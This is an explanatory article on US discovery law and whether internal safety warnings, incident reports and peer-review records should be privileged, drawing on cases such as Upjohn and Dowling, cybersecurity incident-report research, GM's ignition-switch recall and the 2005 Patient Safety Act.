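# Should records of internal safety dissent be protected from discovery? Privilege, anonymity and incident reporting

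## What is a dissent record, and can a court already obtain it?

A dissent record is a written statement by someone inside an organisation that a decision, product or practice is unsafe. It can be an email, a comment on a design document, a line in a committee's minutes or a formal memo to the board. A related record, the incident report, describes an event that caused harm or a near miss, which could have caused harm but did not. Hospitals, airlines and technology companies rely on such records to find faults early. In the United States, these records can become evidence against the organisation that holds them, and lawyers have argued for more than fifty years over whether courts should protect some of them from discovery.

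Suppose an engineer at a carmaker tests a driver-assistance system and finds that it brakes late in heavy rain. She emails her manager to say that the company should not release it, and the manager replies that the launch date will not change. Four months after the release, one of the company's cars hits a cyclist in a downpour while using the system. The cyclist loses the use of a leg and sues, but nobody outside the company knows that the email exists.

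### How the email comes out

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Federal courts follow the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, chiefly Rule 26, and the states have their own versions. *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)* allows a party to obtain any nonprivileged matter that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. To judge proportionality, a court weighs factors including the sum at stake, which side has access to the information, and whether the burden of finding it outweighs the benefit. A single email about the fault in dispute, stored on the company's own server, would easily meet the relevance and proportionality requirements. It need not be admissible at trial, so a judge can order the company to produce it now and decide later whether a jury may see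 it.

The carmaker does not have to volunteer the email. Early in the case, each side must disclose, without being asked, the documents it may use to support its own position, and the carmaker is unlikely to want to use this one. The cyclist's lawyers therefore have to request it under Rule 34, for example by asking for all messages about braking in rain, and the company has 30 days to answer in writing. If it objects, it must say whether it is withholding anything because of the objection. The lawyers can also send the company up to 25 written questions and depose the engineer and her manager (question them under oath before trial). If the company defies an order to produce documents, the judge may treat disputed facts as established or enter judgment against it.

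If the company thinks the email is privileged, it must claim the privilege openly and describe the document well enough for the other side to contest the claim. Since December 2025, Rule 26 has required the parties to discuss early in the case when and how they will do this. Bloomberg Government's *Federal Rules Changes Run the Gamut. Practitioners Must Take Note* attributes the change to the problems caused when a party produces its list of withheld documents at the last minute.

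European courts compel less disclosure. An English litigant must normally disclose documents that damage its own case, so the email might well come out there too, but lawyers in England do not routinely question witnesses under oath before trial. In much of continental Europe, a litigant has to identify the particular document it wants and persuade a judge to order its disclosure, which is hard to do if the litigant doesn't know the email exists.

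The engineer's email could help the cyclist prove negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, which is far easier to show when the company had notice, meaning that it knew of the danger. *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc* (1992), a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, explains that internal safety records can reveal whether a company knew of a hazard, whether it considered the hazard dangerous, and whether it told someone to fix it and what that person then did. Such records also bear on punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond compensating the victim and may require proof of malice. The court's example was a Ford cost memorandum that exposed the company to enormous punitive damages in a 1981 California case. The email would help the cyclist more than a test log showing that the system braked late, because it shows that someone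 who understood the fault told someone who could have delayed the release, and when.

If the manager had ordered more tests and fixed the brakes, the same thread could have helped the carmaker as good evidence of care.

### Five protections that are easy to confuse

People who want to shield records like this one often ask for "confidentiality" or "protection" without specifying who should lose access to what. Those terms can refer to at least five different things.

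| Protection | Who cannot do what | Effect on the engineer's email |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Courts and opposing parties cannot obtain the communication | The cyclist's lawyers never read it |
| Use restriction | A party that has the document cannot use it for a stated purpose, such as proving fault | The lawyers read it and follow it up, but cannot offer it to a jury as proof of negligence |
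| Confidentiality | The recipient cannot reveal the report, or the reporter's name, to outsiders | A journalist cannot get it, but the cyclist's lawyers may still be able to |
| Anonymity | The recipient cannot tell who made the report | The manager reads the warning without knowing whose it is, and so may the lawyers |
| Immunity | An employer, regulator or court cannot punish the protected person or organisation, or hold it liable | Everyone may read it, but the penalty does not follow |

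Federal law already has examples of several of these. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence is a use restriction. If the carmaker repairs the braking software after the crash, the cyclist cannot offer the repair as proof of negligence, though his lawyers can find out about it. The U.S. Supreme Court's *University of Pennsylvania v. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* (1990) involved confidentiality without privilege. Congress had made it a crime for the commission's staff to publicise material from an investigation before court proceedings began, yet employers still had to hand the material over. Similarly, an exemption from public records laws lets an agency refuse a member of the public's request for a report, but does not by itself defeat a litigant's demand for it.

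A judge can add some confidentiality case by case. Under Rule 26(c), the carmaker may ask for a protective order that, for instance, keeps trade secrets from competitors, but the cyclist's lawyers would still have the email. Ira Robbins, a law professor, prefers tools of this sort to new privileges. In *Against an AI Privilege*, an essay about conversations with chatbots, he calls privilege a "categorical sledgehammer" and argues that civil procedure already offers more precise tools. Courts can usually obtain an engineer's report even if her company promised to treat it as confidential, which she may not realize.

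### The lawyer's privilege

Attorney-client privilege is the established privilege most likely to cover messages inside a company. Its modern scope comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). Accountants had discovered that a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug maker, was paying foreign officials to secure business. Upjohn's general counsel sent a questionnaire to its managers abroad, and he and outside lawyers interviewed them and about 33 other employees. The Internal Revenue Service demanded the answers and the interview notes, and Upjohn refused to provide them. The appeals court had limited the privilege to the senior people who direct a company's response to legal advice. The Supreme Court rejected that limit because middle-ranking and junior employees can also cause legal problems for a company and often have the facts its lawyers need.

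So the engineer's rank doesn't rule out attorney-client privilege, but her recipient and her purpose do. Upjohn's employees knew they were answering a lawyer, on their superiors' orders, so that the company could get legal advice. The engineer wrote to her manager, unprompted, to stop a release.

Copying in a lawyer would probably not protect the email, since courts ask why the sender wrote it. The Ninth Circuit's *In re Grand Jury* (2022) holds that a message with both legal and business purposes is privileged only if its primary purpose was getting or giving legal advice. The company in that case had argued for a broader test that would have covered any message written because of a legal need. The judges refused, partly because companies would then have reason "to add layers of lawyers to every business decision". The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. is more generous and, according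 to WilmerHale's *DC Circuit Issues Major Ruling Affirming Broad Applicability of Attorney-Client Privilege*, protects an internal investigation as long as legal advice was "one of the significant purposes". The Ninth Circuit saw merit in that test but left open whether to adopt it, remarking that it would change the outcome only in truly close cases, which would not include an email whose point is "do not ship this".

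If the engineer had instead asked the general counsel whether the release would break product-safety law, her question would probably be privileged, unless the company was using the lawyer's help to further a crime or fraud. But the privilege would belong to the company, which could withhold her question from the cyclist, or waive the privilege and release it, without asking her.

Companies can shield much more from discovery once the harm has happened. FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, ran two internal investigations after federal criminal charges, and a district court ordered it to produce documents from them. In October 2025 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, reversed that order, as Heller, Ongun and colleagues (2025) recount in *Court Upholds Privilege in Internal Investigations*. According to Debevoise's *Sixth Circuit Finds Privilege Applicable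 to Internal Investigation* (2025), the decisive point was that the company had hired outside counsel to provide legal advice, even if it also used the results for business. The carmaker's lawyers could likewise interview the engineer after the crash and withhold their notes. Her original email would be as open to discovery as before, because forwarding an existing document to a lawyer does not make it privileged.

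The privilege also never covers facts. A client need not reveal what he told his lawyer, but the U.S. Supreme Court in *Upjohn* adopted the rule that he "may not refuse to disclose any relevant fact within his knowledge" merely because he also told it to the lawyer. The tax investigators were free to question Upjohn's employees, and had already interviewed about 25 of them. The cyclist's lawyers can therefore ask the engineer under oath whether the system braked late in rain, when she found out and whether she told her manager.

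Litigants sometimes read this rule too broadly. McGuireWoods' *Upjohn's Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025) describes a former deputy sheriff who relied on it to demand the notes of the county lawyer who had investigated her disability claim. The rule lets litigants find out what witnesses know, but it doesn't give them access to the lawyer's notes.

The work-product doctrine separately protects documents that a party or its representative prepares in anticipation of litigation. An opponent can obtain them by showing that it has a substantial need for the material and can't get the equivalent without undue hardship, but a lawyer's own impressions and theories stay protected. The Supreme Court justified this protection in 1947, and again in *Upjohn*, by warning that if opponents could demand lawyers' files, "much of what is now put down in writing would remain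 unwritten". People now voice the same fear about engineers.

The work-product doctrine still does not protect the email. Under the Ninth Circuit's test, a document counts as work product if nobody would have created it in substantially similar form without the prospect of litigation. The engineer was trying to prevent a crash and would have written the same message even if no one could ever sue. Even a formal analysis of an accident's root cause can fail to qualify. According to an article in the National Law Review, courts consider, among other things, whether the company had retained counsel, whether counsel took part, and whether the analysis was routine.

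Writing her worries in a private diary would not have helped either. Robbins points out that diaries are not privileged merely because they are private. According to the e-discovery organisation EDRM, Judge Rakoff ruled in *U.S. v. Heppner* that documents a defendant had generated with AI were neither privileged nor work product.

### A privilege for self-criticism

Since none of this fits internal safety work very well, organisations have asked courts to recognise a self-critical analysis privilege, which would cover an organisation's candid review of its own failings. The privilege began with *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital, Inc* (1970), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. A malpractice plaintiff wanted the minutes of staff meetings about Frank Bredice's death in 1966. The hospital held such meetings because its accrediting body required doctors to review deaths, complications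 and errors at least monthly, on the understanding that what they said would stay confidential. The judge refused the request. "Constructive professional criticism cannot occur in an atmosphere of apprehension", he wrote, and he granted the minutes a qualified privilege that would yield only in extraordinary circumstances.

The ruling relied on a prediction that discovery would end such meetings. The judge had heard testimony from one doctor and cited no hospital where meetings had actually stopped. Legislatures later protected medicine by statute, including through a federal privilege in 2005 that The Federal Lawyer (2013) describes, so hospitals no longer depend on this line of cases, though other industries still do.

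The leading decision for them is *Dowling*. Kevin Dowling, first mate on a cruise ship in Hawaii, slipped on the deck in December 1988 and badly injured his back. He blamed oil leaking from a roller chock, a fitting that keeps mooring lines from chafing. He asked for the ship's safety committee minutes from the preceding year. The company released heavily redacted excerpts from four meetings and claimed the self-critical analysis privilege for the rest. While the claim stood, the captain and the chief mate declined to answer questions about who had known what about the leak. The jury found the company not negligent.

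The appeals court overturned the verdict and ordered a new trial with the minutes. It began from a test that other courts had used, which has four parts:

1. The information comes from a critical self-analysis by the party that claims the privilege.
2. The public has a strong interest in keeping that type of information flowing.
3. Discovery would curtail the flow.
4. The party prepared the document expecting it to stay confidential, and has kept it so.

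Routine safety reviews failed mainly on the third and fourth parts of the test. The court reasoned that companies would keep holding them to avoid lawsuits and a reputation for danger, as carmakers had kept testing after the Ford memorandum cost Ford dearly. The court also doubted that such reviews are normally secret, since there is little point in collecting information about hazards on a ship and then hiding it. It saw nothing unfair in making a company hand over a review it had chosen to carry out, though a self-damning assessment required by the government might be different.

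The reasoning is weakest in the third part. Carmakers' continued testing shows that companies will go on holding reviews, but not that the people in the room will speak as frankly or that anyone will write down what they say. The court cited no evidence on either point. The U.S. Supreme Court had made much the same point in *Upjohn* eleven years earlier. The government had argued that fear of liability would lead companies to consult their lawyers with or without a privilege, and the Court answered that without one, the depth and quality of their investigations would still suffer.

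The Ninth Circuit also distinguished reviews before an accident from investigations after it. It did not disagree with a 1987 decision that had protected the opinions and recommendations in a railway's accident report, since people are more likely to hold back when explaining harm that has already happened. But it thought the whole purpose of a pre-accident review is to avoid litigation, so it would be "perverse" to suppose that fear of litigation would stifle one. The engineer's email falls in the unprotected, pre-accident category. It may also fail the first part of the test, because it is one employee's objection and not an analysis that the company undertook.

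Claims of privilege occasionally succeed. Foley & Lardner's *Can the Self-Critical Analysis Privilege Protect Sensitive Company Product Evaluations?* describes *Tice v. American Airlines*, in which a district court shielded "top to bottom" safety reports that the airline had commissioned from consultants. The people seeking the reports were employees who alleged age discrimination after the airline forced them to retire, not people hurt by a safety failure.

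### Why a court is unlikely to invent a new privilege

Rule 501 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets federal judges recognise new privileges "in the light of reason and experience". Two Supreme Court decisions, six years apart, show how they use this power.

In 1985 the University of Pennsylvania denied tenure to Rosalie Tung, an associate professor at its business school, and she alleged discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the federal law against discrimination at work, demanded her tenure file and those of five men. The university argued that academics would stop writing honest assessments if outsiders could read them. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument. It held that Congress had given the commission broad access to evidence without an exception for peer review, and that legislators should weigh the competing interests. The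 Court expected that a privilege for universities would lead to many similar claims from publishers, musicians, lawyers and others. It was also unwilling to assume that most reviewers would become less candid. Some evaluations would be disclosed even under the university's own proposal, so without the privilege any chilling effect (people speaking or writing less candidly because they fear legal consequences) would be "only incrementally worsened", as quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *Excerpts From the Court's Decision*.

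By contrast, the U.S. Supreme Court recognised a privilege for psychotherapy in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). Mary Lu Redmond, a police officer, had shot a man dead and then attended about 50 counselling sessions with a social worker. The man's family sued and sought the notes. The Court's central argument was that refusing a privilege would gain litigants very little, because without one patients would not make the damaging admissions and there would be nothing to discover. The Court also relied on the fact that all 50 states and the District of Columbia already had some form of the privilege.

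A judge today would most likely refuse to privilege an engineer's warning email, as the Supreme Court refused to privilege tenure files. Supporters of protection can argue from *Jaffee* that if engineers stop writing warnings because a court may read them, the cyclist gains nothing from his right to obtain them. But *Jaffee* concerned a patient who can simply stay silent and a treatment that depends on trust. An engineer has other reasons to speak up, including her conscience and the wish to avoid blame later, and the states have no comparable consensus on protecting what she writes.

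In the United States, the cyclist's lawyers can normally obtain the email. A government agency might claim the separate privilege for its internal deliberations, but a private carmaker has no equivalent. If the warning was only spoken, the lawyers could still ask both people about it under oath. They would then be relying on two people's memories, and the manager would have good reason to recall the warning as less definite than it was.

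## Does fear of lawsuits keep safety concerns off the record?

The carmaker's engineer raised the late braking in an email, which the cyclist's lawyers can obtain. She could have raised it by telephone or in a meeting where nobody took notes, which would have left no written record. Her employer can protect itself from the next such email by acting on warnings before anyone gets hurt, or by teaching its engineers not to write them. Lawyers, investigators and court cases provide plenty of evidence that companies discourage damaging documents, but it is much harder to say whether more people get hurt as a result.

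### Why a written warning might make a company careful

In 2023 the AI researcher Stephen Casper called the pressure to act the "6D effect", short for "Duty to Due Diligence from Discoverable Documentation of Dangers". The term describes an incentive, not a legal doctrine. An injured person has a much stronger case if the company knew of the danger, and an email is often the easiest way to prove that it knew. Once the engineer has sent her email, releasing the system becomes riskier for the carmaker, because a later lawsuit is more likely to succeed and to end in punitive damages. A manager who would have ignored a remark over lunch may therefore pay for more tests. Casper advised people at companies doing risky work to insist on discussing dangers in writing.

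The most practical objection is that a warning can be expensive even when it is wrong. Suppose another engineer guesses in an email that the car's cameras fog up in the rain. The cyclist's lawyers can build an argument on that guess, and the carmaker then has to pay lawyers and experts to disprove it, which may cost more than settling. So even a careful company has some reason to discourage speculation by email. But most early warnings are speculation. An engineer who has seen the brakes respond late twice doesn't yet know why, and a rule against guessing in writing would stop her warning too.

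A company can also overreact to a written warning. An engineer who works on train systems says drivers could once sound the horn more quietly than the regulations allow. After someone pointed this out in an email, new trains got louder horns, which in the engineer's view saved no lives and bothered everyone living near the line. This is one person's unverified account, but the incentive is plausible because refusing to spend money on safety looks bad in court even when the refusal was sensible.

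Other critics doubt that the document adds much, since the engineer could testify that she warned her manager. If the carmaker replied that no record of the conversation exists, the cyclist's lawyers could show the jury the company's policy of avoiding such records. That would hurt the company's case if it had denied the conversation, but not if the manager only vaguely remembered it. The lawyers would also have to find the engineer and ask her the right question, whereas a search for messages about braking would turn up her email even if they had never heard of her.

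Casper's argument is strongest when a warning has already been written. A company may usually delete old messages under a routine policy, but not once it expects a lawsuit over them. After an engineer has sent a warning about the brakes, fixing them is therefore the surest way for the company to reduce its risk of losing in court. But before anyone writes such a warning, the company can train its engineers to be careful about what they put in writing, which costs far less than a redesign.

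### What lawyers keep out of reports on cyberattacks

The most detailed evidence that companies keep problems off the record for fear of lawsuits comes from cybersecurity. When hackers break into a company's network, it often hires outside investigators to work out how they got in. Lawyers commonly direct the investigation, partly to improve the chance that its results will count as privileged or as work product. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) examines how this affects the written record.

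The researchers held 69 interviews of 30 to 60 minutes with lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others between 2020 and 2022. Cyber insurers keep lists of approved firms for their customers to call after an attack, and the researchers reached 70% of the law firms and 65% of the investigation firms that work with more than two major insurers. They did not record the calls, because early discussions suggested that recording would make people uncomfortable or drive them away. At least two of the three authors joined each call, and one took notes. They later sent every participant a summary and asked for corrections, which led to only minor changes.

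About half of the 23 lawyers told investigators, as standard practice, not to write a final report, and none always encouraged one. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups". Lawyers were more willing to commission a report if the victim's security had been good, so the most instructive attacks were the least likely to be written up. One lawyer explained that when security had been poor, the findings could be "just so bad that you don't want to reduce that to writing".

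Lawyers who did allow a report edited it heavily. One gave investigators the guideline "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days with lawyers who objected to the statement that a particular server was vulnerable. Several lawyers especially wanted to keep out recommendations. One worried that if investigators listed nine improvements, the client made three, and a later attack exploited one of the remaining gaps, the list would help prove negligence.

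In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One, an American bank that had suffered a major data breach in 2019, to hand over its investigators' report, because business needs rather than legal ones had driven the work. Practice shifted after the ruling. One lawyer estimated that about 75% of cases had produced a written report before it, and that at least 75% now produced none. Another avoided reports whenever a lawsuit was likely, because "it's much easier to just say 'I'm sorry, we don't have one'". These accounts are more persuasive than a general complaint about lawyers because they link the loss of legal protection to a drop in written reports. However, the 75% figures are one lawyer's recollection, not a count of cases.

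*Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023), presented at the computer-security conference USENIX Security, draws on an overlapping set of about 70 interviews and also counts the firms that insurers listed. Four law firms, 6% of the law firms counted, held 38% of the relationships with insurers, so a few firms' habits can shape the response to many attacks. One of the largest American cyber insurers saw an investigator's report in fewer than 5% of its claims. Its underwriters, who decide what cover to offer and at what price, had few other ways to learn which defences work.

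Lawyers still recommend much of this approach. *Cyber Incident Response*, a June 2026 advisory from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, suggests that companies hire investigators through counsel to help preserve privilege.

The engineer's email is more like a security assessment made before an attack than a report written after one, and there is weaker evidence that fear of lawsuits suppresses these assessments. Lawyers did tone them down. One received an assessment so full of red warnings that it was "like a plaintiff's dream", and told the investigators to leave it as a draft. But most of the people Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed thought that companies would keep commissioning assessments because the security benefits outweighed the legal risk. Schwarcz and colleagues found so little distortion in these assessments that they left them out of the new privilege they propose. These findings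 partly support the Ninth Circuit's prediction in *Dowling*.

The researchers acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common a practice is or what causes it. Many participants also had something to gain. Lawyers who stress privilege keep control of the response and the fees that go with it, while investigators who recommend improvements may hope to sell them. The researchers did not interview companies' general counsel. Still, lawyers and investigators who disagreed about whether the missing reports mattered gave similar explanations for their absence, and the lawyers were describing their own conduct.

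### Rules about words at Google and General Motors

Some companies give all their employees similar instructions. The Association of Corporate Counsel, which represents in-house lawyers, has published advice on "safe communication" and how to avoid creating "bad documents".

In its lawsuit over Google's dominance of internet search, the U.S. Department of Justice described a company policy called "Communicate with Care". The department said Google trained employees to hold sensitive conversations in chats with the history switched off, which were automatically deleted after 24 hours. Google replied that the department still had the material it needed. Judge Amit Mehta, who ruled against Google in 2024, was taken aback by how far the company had gone to avoid a paper trail, but he did not sanction it. In a separate case brought by the games company Epic, Judge James Donato told jurors they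 could infer that the deleted chats would have hurt Google.

Both lawsuits were about competition, so they show that a large company kept frank discussion off the record, but not that a safety warning went missing. A judge can punish a company for destroying messages it had a duty to keep, but there is usually no penalty if its employees never wrote anything down.

General Motors applied similar rules to safety. In 2014 it began recalling cars with faulty ignition switches, which had been linked to thirteen documented deaths by then, and it paid a $35 million fine for failing to report the defect. Its training materials had told employees to avoid the word "defect" and write that a part did not perform to design. The company hired a lawyer, Anton Valukas, to investigate. Some employees told him they took no notes at safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any.

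*Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) draws on Valukas's report to describe two habits that had names inside GM. In the "GM salute", people at a meeting folded their arms and pointed at others to show that the responsibility was theirs. In the "GM nod", everyone agreed that someone should act but knew that nobody would.

Viscusi, an economist at Vanderbilt University, thinks lawsuits helped create this culture. In the 1970s and 1980s, the big American carmakers wrote detailed studies that weighed the cost of a safety feature against the deaths it would prevent. Plaintiffs' lawyers used the studies against the companies, juries awarded huge damages, and the companies apparently stopped doing such studies. Valukas's report mentions no study of this kind on the ignition switch or any other safety question. That fits Viscusi's explanation but doesn't prove it, since no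 GM manager is on record saying the company gave up these studies because of juries. The salute and the nod could also come from ordinary reluctance to take on an expensive problem.

### Do jurors punish a company for weighing the risk?

In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered GM to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages to six people burned when a drunk driver rear-ended their Chevrolet Malibu. The judge later cut the sum to about $1.1 billion. The plaintiffs' lawyers relied on an old internal memo, which estimated that preventing deaths from fuel fires was worth about $2.40 per car. They argued that GM could have moved the fuel tank to a safer place for $8.59.

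The memo's calculation was wrong as well as off-putting. It valued each life at about $200,000, roughly what courts awarded families. Economists instead use the value of a statistical life, which they estimate from the extra pay workers receive for accepting small risks of death. At the time of the trial, this was about $7 million. Viscusi calculates that with this figure, the benefit of moving the tank would have been about $77 per car, so GM should have moved it. The verdict therefore doesn't show how a jury would treat a company that had done the calculation correctly.

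In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi (2000) gave 489 jury-eligible adults written accounts of a car accident. In the versions summarised below, the carmaker could have prevented ten expected deaths by spending $40 million ($400 per vehicle) on a different electrical system. Courts had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation, and the company had since changed the design. Each group read a different version of how the company had reached its original decision. Participants then received standard jury instructions and decided whether to award punitive damages, and how much. Viscusi later tested two more versions on another 206 people.

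| What participants read about the company | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| It did no analysis and thought any risk was small | 85% | $1 million |
| It did an analysis that valued a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| It did an analysis that valued a life at $3 million, as the road-safety regulator then did | No lower | $10 million |
| A staff engineer did an analysis that the company never used (second study) | 89% | $3 million |
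| It did an analysis, and similar ones had led to other safety features (second study) | 76% | $1 million |

The company that followed the government's method received the largest punitive awards. Viscusi suspects that jurors anchored on the $3 million figure and named a larger number to give the company a stronger incentive than it had given itself. The abstract of the original working paper reports that analyses also made punitive awards more frequent, but his 2015 account shows a clear change only in their size.

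Even when the company had skipped the analysis, 85% of participants wanted to punish it. Skipping the analysis made the typical award smaller but did not make an award much less likely. In the version with the staff engineer, which is the closest to a dissent record, the median award was three times as large as with no analysis. The share favouring punishment differed by four points, which could easily be chance with only about a hundred people in the group. But the engineer had weighed costs against benefits and had not objected to anything, and none of the versions in the table includes an employee who warned that the product was unsafe.

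MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, accepted the results for the sake of argument but questioned Viscusi's explanation. Viscusi had blamed hindsight bias, the tendency, once you know an event happened, to think it was more predictable than it was. MacCoun pointed out that every participant knew about the same accident, so hindsight alone can't explain why some groups awarded more than others. Participants may have thought it worse to accept deaths knowingly than to overlook a risk. If so, the jurors were applying a moral view that economists reject. Far fewer people would call the jurors' anger a mistake if a company had ignored a clear warning.

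Vidmar (2004), in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, attacked the wider programme of mock-jury research that Viscusi was part of. He objected that the mock trials were very short and left out much of what a defendant would say in a real trial, including its own proposal for damages. He also noted that Exxon had paid for much of the research and then cited it in its own litigation, although he did not show that Exxon paid for this experiment.

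Viscusi's participants also answered alone, whereas real jurors deliberate. Feigenson's *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* lists among the main findings of the same research programme that deliberation made awards larger and more variable, so the experiment doesn't necessarily overstate the risk to companies. Viscusi ran both experiments in the table, so the second is not an independent replication of the first.

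Punitive awards are rare in real courts. Vidmar and Mary Rose counted about 23 a year in Florida's state courts between 1989 and 1998. Only about 7% came from product liability cases, or fewer than two a year in a large state. Company lawyers may still fear them, because a single award can be enormous and most cases settle before anyone learns what a jury would have decided.

### Do fewer records mean more accidents?

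The investigators in the cybersecurity study gave practical reasons to think that missing reports do harm. The person who heard the advice may leave before anyone acts on it. Without a report, a technical team that wants money for better defences can't show its directors an outside expert's recommendation. Some advice is impossible to give aloud, such as a list of 7,000 internet addresses to block. Investigators also said that lawyers often made mistakes when they passed on the findings themselves.

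Many of the lawyers disagreed and thought a spoken briefing or a memo they had written themselves was enough. The interviews can't settle this, because nobody tracked which companies were hacked again. Woods and colleagues conclude that lawyer-led responses make it harder for companies to learn, but that their net effect is hard to evaluate. Lawyers also manage the response and tell clients whom they must notify.

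Comparing companies that wrote reports with companies that did not would be a misleading way to test whether going without a report leads to more attacks. Lawyers avoid reports when security was poor, so the companies without them would probably suffer more attacks anyway. A fairer test would follow similar companies before and after a ruling like the one against Capital One. It would also need to count attacks that companies have strong reasons not to disclose.

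It would also have to allow for the 6D effect, since some warnings that people still write may lead to repairs because a court could read them. Nobody has measured that effect either. Silence was only part of the problem at GM, where people at safety meetings agreed aloud that something needed fixing and then nobody fixed it. Minutes of those meetings might have forced someone to act, or they might only have given the families' lawyers better evidence.

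## What happened when medicine gave safety reviews their own privilege?

American hospitals hold meetings much like GM's, where people who know the work discuss what went wrong and who should fix it. States were the first to protect the records of many of these meetings, and Congress added a federal privilege in 2005. Judges have since argued at length about which documents it covers, but the question of whether it makes hospital staff more candid has received much less attention.

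### What the states protected

In medical peer review, a committee of doctors decides whether a colleague treated patients properly or should keep the right to practise at the hospital. Every state requires peer review, and nearly every state gives the committee's records some protection. Florida's statute, quoted in Judge Brasher's opinion in *In re BayCare Medical Group, Inc* (2024), keeps those records out of discovery and evidence when a patient sues over the care that the committee reviewed.

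These statutes had gaps. In 2014, Kentucky's still did not apply to malpractice suits, where hospitals would most want it. Federal courts hearing federal claims did not have to follow state privileges. A 1986 federal law gave peer reviewers some immunity from lawsuits but did not make their records privileged, and according to The Federal Lawyer, some courts concluded that Congress had deliberately withheld the privilege. In 2007 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, declined to create a peer review privilege for civil rights cases, much as the Supreme Court had declined to protect tenure files.

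*To Err Is Human*, a 1999 report from the Institute of Medicine, estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 hospital patients a year, and it blamed faulty systems more than reckless individuals. One hospital may see a particular drug mix-up only once in ten years, so noticing the pattern requires pooling reports from many hospitals. But hospitals had little reason to share reports that a patient's lawyer might obtain. A Senate committee concluded that without protection "errors will continue to be hidden and errors will be repeated", and Congress passed the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act in 2005.

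### How the 2005 Act works

Participation is voluntary. A hospital that wants the privilege goes through these steps:

1. It signs up with a patient safety organisation, a body whose main activity is improving care and which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has listed. The organisation must work with more than one healthcare provider and cannot be a health insurer.
2. It sets up a "patient safety evaluation system", in practice often a secure database, to collect and analyse information for the organisation.
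3. Staff enter reports and analyses. Protection starts when the hospital documents that it has collected the information in this system. HHS chose this starting point because hospitals would otherwise rush everything to the organisation in order to protect it.
4. The hospital sends the material on. Until then it can take a document back out and use it for something else, but the document then loses its protection.
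5. The organisation looks for patterns across hospitals and advises them. De-identified data can go into a national network of databases.

Material that follows this route becomes "patient safety work product". Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare § 299b–22*, no federal, state or local court may order a hospital to produce it, and a patient cannot use it as evidence in a civil case. Regulators cannot subpoena it, and it is exempt from public records laws. The material is also confidential, and anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses it in a form that identifies a provider faces a civil penalty, which the statute set at up to $10,000 for each disclosure.

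The exceptions to the privilege are narrow. A judge may release the material for a criminal case, but only after reading it in private and finding that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and is not reasonably available elsewhere. A hospital may disclose it if every provider it identifies agrees. The hospital may also show the material to the Food and Drug Administration or to its accrediting body without losing the privilege. There is no exception for injured patients, even when their need for the material would be great enough to overcome work-product protection.

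The Act also protects the person who reports. A hospital may not dismiss an employee or deny her a promotion because she reported in good faith, whether directly to the organisation or to the hospital so that it could pass the report on. If it does, she can sue for reinstatement and back pay, and can use the protected material as far as her case requires.

The privilege does not cover medical records, bills, discharge information or other original records. It also does not cover anything the hospital collects or keeps separately from its evaluation system, and sending a copy to the safety organisation does not protect the original. Whether a document is privileged can therefore depend on why it was written. The guidance *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005* (HHS, 2016) gives the example of a list of the staff on duty. A routine rota is open to discovery, but a list that the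 hospital compiles for the safety organisation after an incident may be privileged.

The definition does not require anyone to have been hurt, so it can cover a dissent record as well as an incident report. If a nurse writes a report for the safety organisation saying that her ward has too few staff at night to help patients to the bathroom, that report could qualify. If she emails the same words to her manager to get another nurse on the shift, she is in much the same position as the carmaker's engineer, and a court could probably obtain the email.

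### One patient's fall

Marietta Jones entered a Baptist Health hospital in Paducah, Kentucky, in May 2022 with symptoms of liver disease. She fell while walking to the bathroom with one caregiver beside her, and the next day staff found she had broken her hip. Her illness had left her confused, and she does not remember the fall. According to the trial judge, her medical record did not show where or how she fell.

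Jones sued for negligence and asked for all incident reports. The hospital identified an 8-page incident report from the day of the fall and a 40-page root cause analysis, a later study of why she fell and what should change. It claimed both were privileged. The trial judge ordered the hospital to hand over the incident report and the factual parts of the analysis, because Jones had no good account of her own accident.

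In December 2025 the Kentucky Supreme Court allowed discovery of only the incident report. Justice Bisig explained in *Marietta Gelanie Jones v. William Anthony Kitchen* (2025) that a state regulation requires hospitals to track incidents, and that this hospital's own policy required nurses to complete such a report before the end of the shift. The hospital would have had to create the report whether or not it worked with a safety organisation. The hospital objected that the regulation mentioned only incidents such as drug reactions and medication errors, but the court read these as examples rather than a complete list.

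The entire root cause analysis stayed secret because the Act protects whole "reports" and "analyses". The court found nothing in the Act that lets a judge disclose the facts separately, even to a patient who needs them.

The table shows what a lawyer in Jones's position can get. The rows on routine records and the special staff list come from HHS's examples, and neither kind of record was in dispute in her case.

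| Record | Can the patient's lawyer get it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Medical record | Yes | The Act leaves it outside the privilege |
| Incident report | Yes, in Kentucky | State rules require the hospital to track incidents |
| Root cause analysis | No, including the facts in it | The hospital prepared it for the safety organisation and sent it there |
| Staff rota, equipment maintenance log | Normally yes | The hospital keeps them for routine purposes |
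| List of staff compiled only for the safety organisation | No | It has no other required purpose |
| What the caregiver saw | Yes, by questioning the caregiver under oath | The privilege covers the report, not the witness's knowledge |

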